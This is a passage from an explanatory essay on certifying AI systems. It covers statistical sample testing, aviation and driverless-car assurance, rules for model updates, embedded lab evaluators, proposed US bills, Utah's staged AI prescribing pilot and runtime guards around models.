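By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the same legal presumption.

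### Random samples from a defined domain

The TÜV AUSTRIA scheme, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, applies Nessler and colleagues' approach of testing on random samples from a precisely described domain. The description must include a procedure for drawing the samples. The maker also derives minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis, and the system must meet them in a statistical test.

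The sampling procedure can change what a result means. One example in the white paper is a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. A factory that mostly makes red parts would need to know which procedure the auditors used.

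Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94 out of 100 samples right. It does not pass, because a system with only 90% accuracy would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, and the test allows at most 5%. If it gets 188 out of 200 right, which is also 94%, it passes, because that chance drops to 3.2%.

Good systems can also easily fail small tests. With 100 samples, a system needs 96 correct answers to pass, so one with a true accuracy of 94% would pass only about 28% of the time. With 200 samples, it would pass about 58% of the time, which gives makers a good reason to pay for larger tests.

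The auditors also check whether information about the test data could have reached the training. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a published pneumonia detector whose developers had randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 patients between training and validation. Many patients therefore appeared in both groups, and the model had partly learned to recognise the patients. It performed worse once the developers kept each patient in one group. In their own audits, Schweighofer and colleagues have found companies that imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters and never collected real examples. Others tested only on data from German-speaking countries although they planned to sell throughout Europe.

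The certificate has no official status under the AI Act, though Schweighofer and colleagues expect the approach to meet the coming standards. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the full catalogue of requirements is not public, so other auditors cannot apply it. The scheme suits a scratch detector better than a chatbot, because it would be very hard to write a sampling procedure that covers everything people might ask a chatbot.

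### Aircraft and driverless cars

The DO-178 standard requires engineers to trace ordinary aircraft software back to its requirements. They can't do this with a neural network, because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. Levy and Perl describe a working group that the European standards organisation EUROCAE set up, in coordination with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to find another method.

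EASA's 2024 guidance calls its approach learning assurance. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, keeps separate data for the final test, and documents the training. The guidance covers AI that assists a crew or works alongside it, not AI that replaces it. The FAA's 2024 AI safety roadmap also favours starting with lower-risk uses. These limits seem sensible, because no affordable test programme could show that a trained model fails less than once in a billion hours.

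UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the safety case. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles, but it lists many hazards and other topics that the developer must address. The developer also has to measure whether the assumptions in the argument hold in use. If the argument assumes that the car detects pedestrians at least 50 metres away, the developer should count how often it first detects one at less than 50 metres.

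This flexibility lets a developer combine simulation, road tests and engineering analysis. But two companies can both follow UL 4600 and reach very different levels of safety, so the result depends heavily on the assessor.

### When is an updated model a new product?

Black Buffalo can keep printing new walls under the same evaluation report as long as it uses the same printers and concrete mix. AI developers can't carry an approval over to a new model this way, because training again by the same method can produce a model that behaves differently outside the test. Most schemes therefore approve a particular trained model and need a rule for handling later changes by the developer.

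TÜV AUSTRIA has the strictest rule on changes to a model. Its statistical guarantees apply only to the exact weights the auditors tested, so changing the weights invalidates them. Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on models that stay fixed in service, and a retrained model must be verified again. Under UL 4600, the developer works out which parts of the safety case a change affects and revises those.

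The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it changes the system's purpose or affects whether the system meets the requirements. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the maker described in advance do not count as substantial.

The FDA developed this idea further in its December 2024 guidance, which lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with an AI device. The plan lists the intended changes, assesses their risks, and describes how the maker will collect data for each change and retrain, test and release the updated device. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it for new types of scanner and commit to a minimum accuracy on each. The plan allows the maker to release a retrained version without asking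 the FDA again only if that version meets the plan's criteria. The plan cannot cover a new medical purpose.

The FDA also asks makers to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes. Such an assessment would have been useful for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which included several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. But a change plan works only if the maker can predict what it will want to change. This is realistic for an X-ray program, but much less so for a general-purpose model, whose next version may be able to do things that nobody listed.

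Repeated testing also raises the risk of approving an inadequate model. A test at the usual 5% level passes an inadequate model at most one time in twenty. If a developer tests twelve inadequate versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 46%. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss two ways to keep the total risk at 5%.

In fixed sequence testing, auditors test each update at the full 5% level but stop at the first failure. The chance of approving any inadequate update is at most 5%, because none can be approved unless the first inadequate one passes. The disadvantage is that one failure blocks all later updates under the same plan, even if it happened by chance.

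The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the updates in advance. With four planned updates, each might get 1.25%. If the first update passes, the second gets the first one's share as well as its own, so the auditors test it at 2.5%. If the first fails, its share is lost and the second has to pass at 1.25%. The second update would then need about 4,400 tests without a failure, instead of the usual 3,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Developers who often release weak updates would therefore face longer tests.

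A certified model can also become less accurate if its inputs change, even without an update. Checking the answers may be expensive, so Schweighofer and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs. They prove that the error rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which measures how much of the probability has moved. If 3% has moved, a 1% error rate could rise to at most 4%. The proof assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same, so it would not cover a change in the tax rules.

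### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

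In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Evaluators inside a company may see unfavourable results that the company would not have published. Withheld results were a large part of the problem with the Grenfell Tower cladding and insulation, whose makers kept bad fire tests to themselves. But the evaluators do not certify anything, and neither arrangement includes a fixed pass mark or lets them stop a release. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business.

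Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the government that kind of power over AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, each of the three major proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to certification because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

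A regulator with the power to block a model would still have to decide what evidence justifies blocking it. A boiler inspector can point to a pressure that the vessel did not hold. Developers would probably challenge a decision based on an evaluator's overall impression, so the regulator would need to publish its tests and criteria before using them.

### A hundred patients, then five hundred

Utah is approving an AI system in stages. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

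Suppose the doctors find no errors at any stage, each patient gets one prescription, and the weekly sample is 20 patients. By the rule of three divided by the number of tests, the results would support these limits:

| Stage | Prescriptions checked so far | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | 500 | 0.6% |
| After a year of weekly samples | 1,540 | 0.2% |

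The first stage can therefore rule out a system that is often wrong, but not one that is wrong for one patient in 50. Even the first 500 patients would be too few to reliably detect rare, serious mistakes. If the system made one such mistake in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none.

The order of the stages makes sense because in the first stage, when the least is known about the system, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, patients may already be using the medicine when a doctor finds a mistake, but the evidence so far suggests that mistakes are not very common. This order is safer than letting driverless cars drive their first miles without a human driver.

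The weekly sample mainly shows whether something has changed. If the error rate rose to 5%, a sample of 20 would include at least one error in about 64% of weeks. If it rose only to 1%, the doctors would take five or six weeks on average to see the first error. By then, at 1,000 patients a week, about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

These figures assume that the doctors notice every error. A doctor who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully. The doctors may also know only what the patient reported. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the AI and the doctor could both approve an unsuitable cream, and the review would record no error. If the company retrained its model after the 300th patient, the count would have to start again, even if the legal permission continued.

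### A simple guard around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby propose certifying the whole system around a model and justifying the certification in an assurance case, a structured argument like the safety case that UL 4600 requires. Engineers break a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

For the Utah pilot, the main claim might be that the AI's prescriptions are acceptably safe for adults with acne. The smaller claims could be that the system prescribes only suitable medicines, that it asks about pregnancy and allergies, and that doctors notice its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to be complete enough that if they are all true, the main claim must be true too.

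Bloomfield and Rushby consider confirmation bias one of the main hazards of assurance. To counter it, they also want reviewers to attach doubts, which they call defeaters, to any part of the argument. A reviewer might object, for example, that patients may leave out a pregnancy. The engineers must answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows that this hazard is real. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers that mattered. An assurance case organises the evidence, but it still needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it.

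When engineers can't give strong assurance for one component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding another to compensate. The second component can be a guard, which is simpler and checks the model's output while the system runs, blocking anything outside safe limits. Engineers can build the guard without knowing how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Operators similarly protect a nuclear reactor with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity.

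Suppose a model controls a warehouse robot and gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 runs. If a guard misses one in 1,000 of these commands, a dangerous command gets through only once in 10 million runs. Testing the whole system to show this would take about 30 million runs without a failure. Testing the guard separately would also take about 30 million runs, because it requires 3,000 dangerous commands of the kind the model really gives, and these have to be collected by running the model.

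The guard therefore has to be simple enough for engineers to understand. If it is a short program that cuts the power whenever the robot exceeds a safe speed, they can use ordinary methods to check it for every command the model could give. They still have to choose the right limits, since a slow robot can block a fire exit. The guard can also create new hazards, for example by stopping the robot in a doorway.

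Guards are much harder to build for general-purpose models, because a developer that doesn't know how customers will use its model can't list the hazards or decide what a guard should measure. Bloomfield and Rushby think the companies that build applications must do most of this work. They suggest model developers study some representative applications in detail to learn which general claims about a model would help those companies.

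A general-purpose model may also have no simple quantity to check. A short program can measure a robot's speed, but it can't determine whether a paragraph of advice will harm the person who reads it. Developers often use a second trained model as a filter, but nobody can calculate when that model will fail either.

The Utah pilot avoids some of this difficulty because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. An ordinary program can check whether a prescription is on the list, which limits the harm if the model makes a mistake, but there is no such list for a chatbot that answers any medical question.
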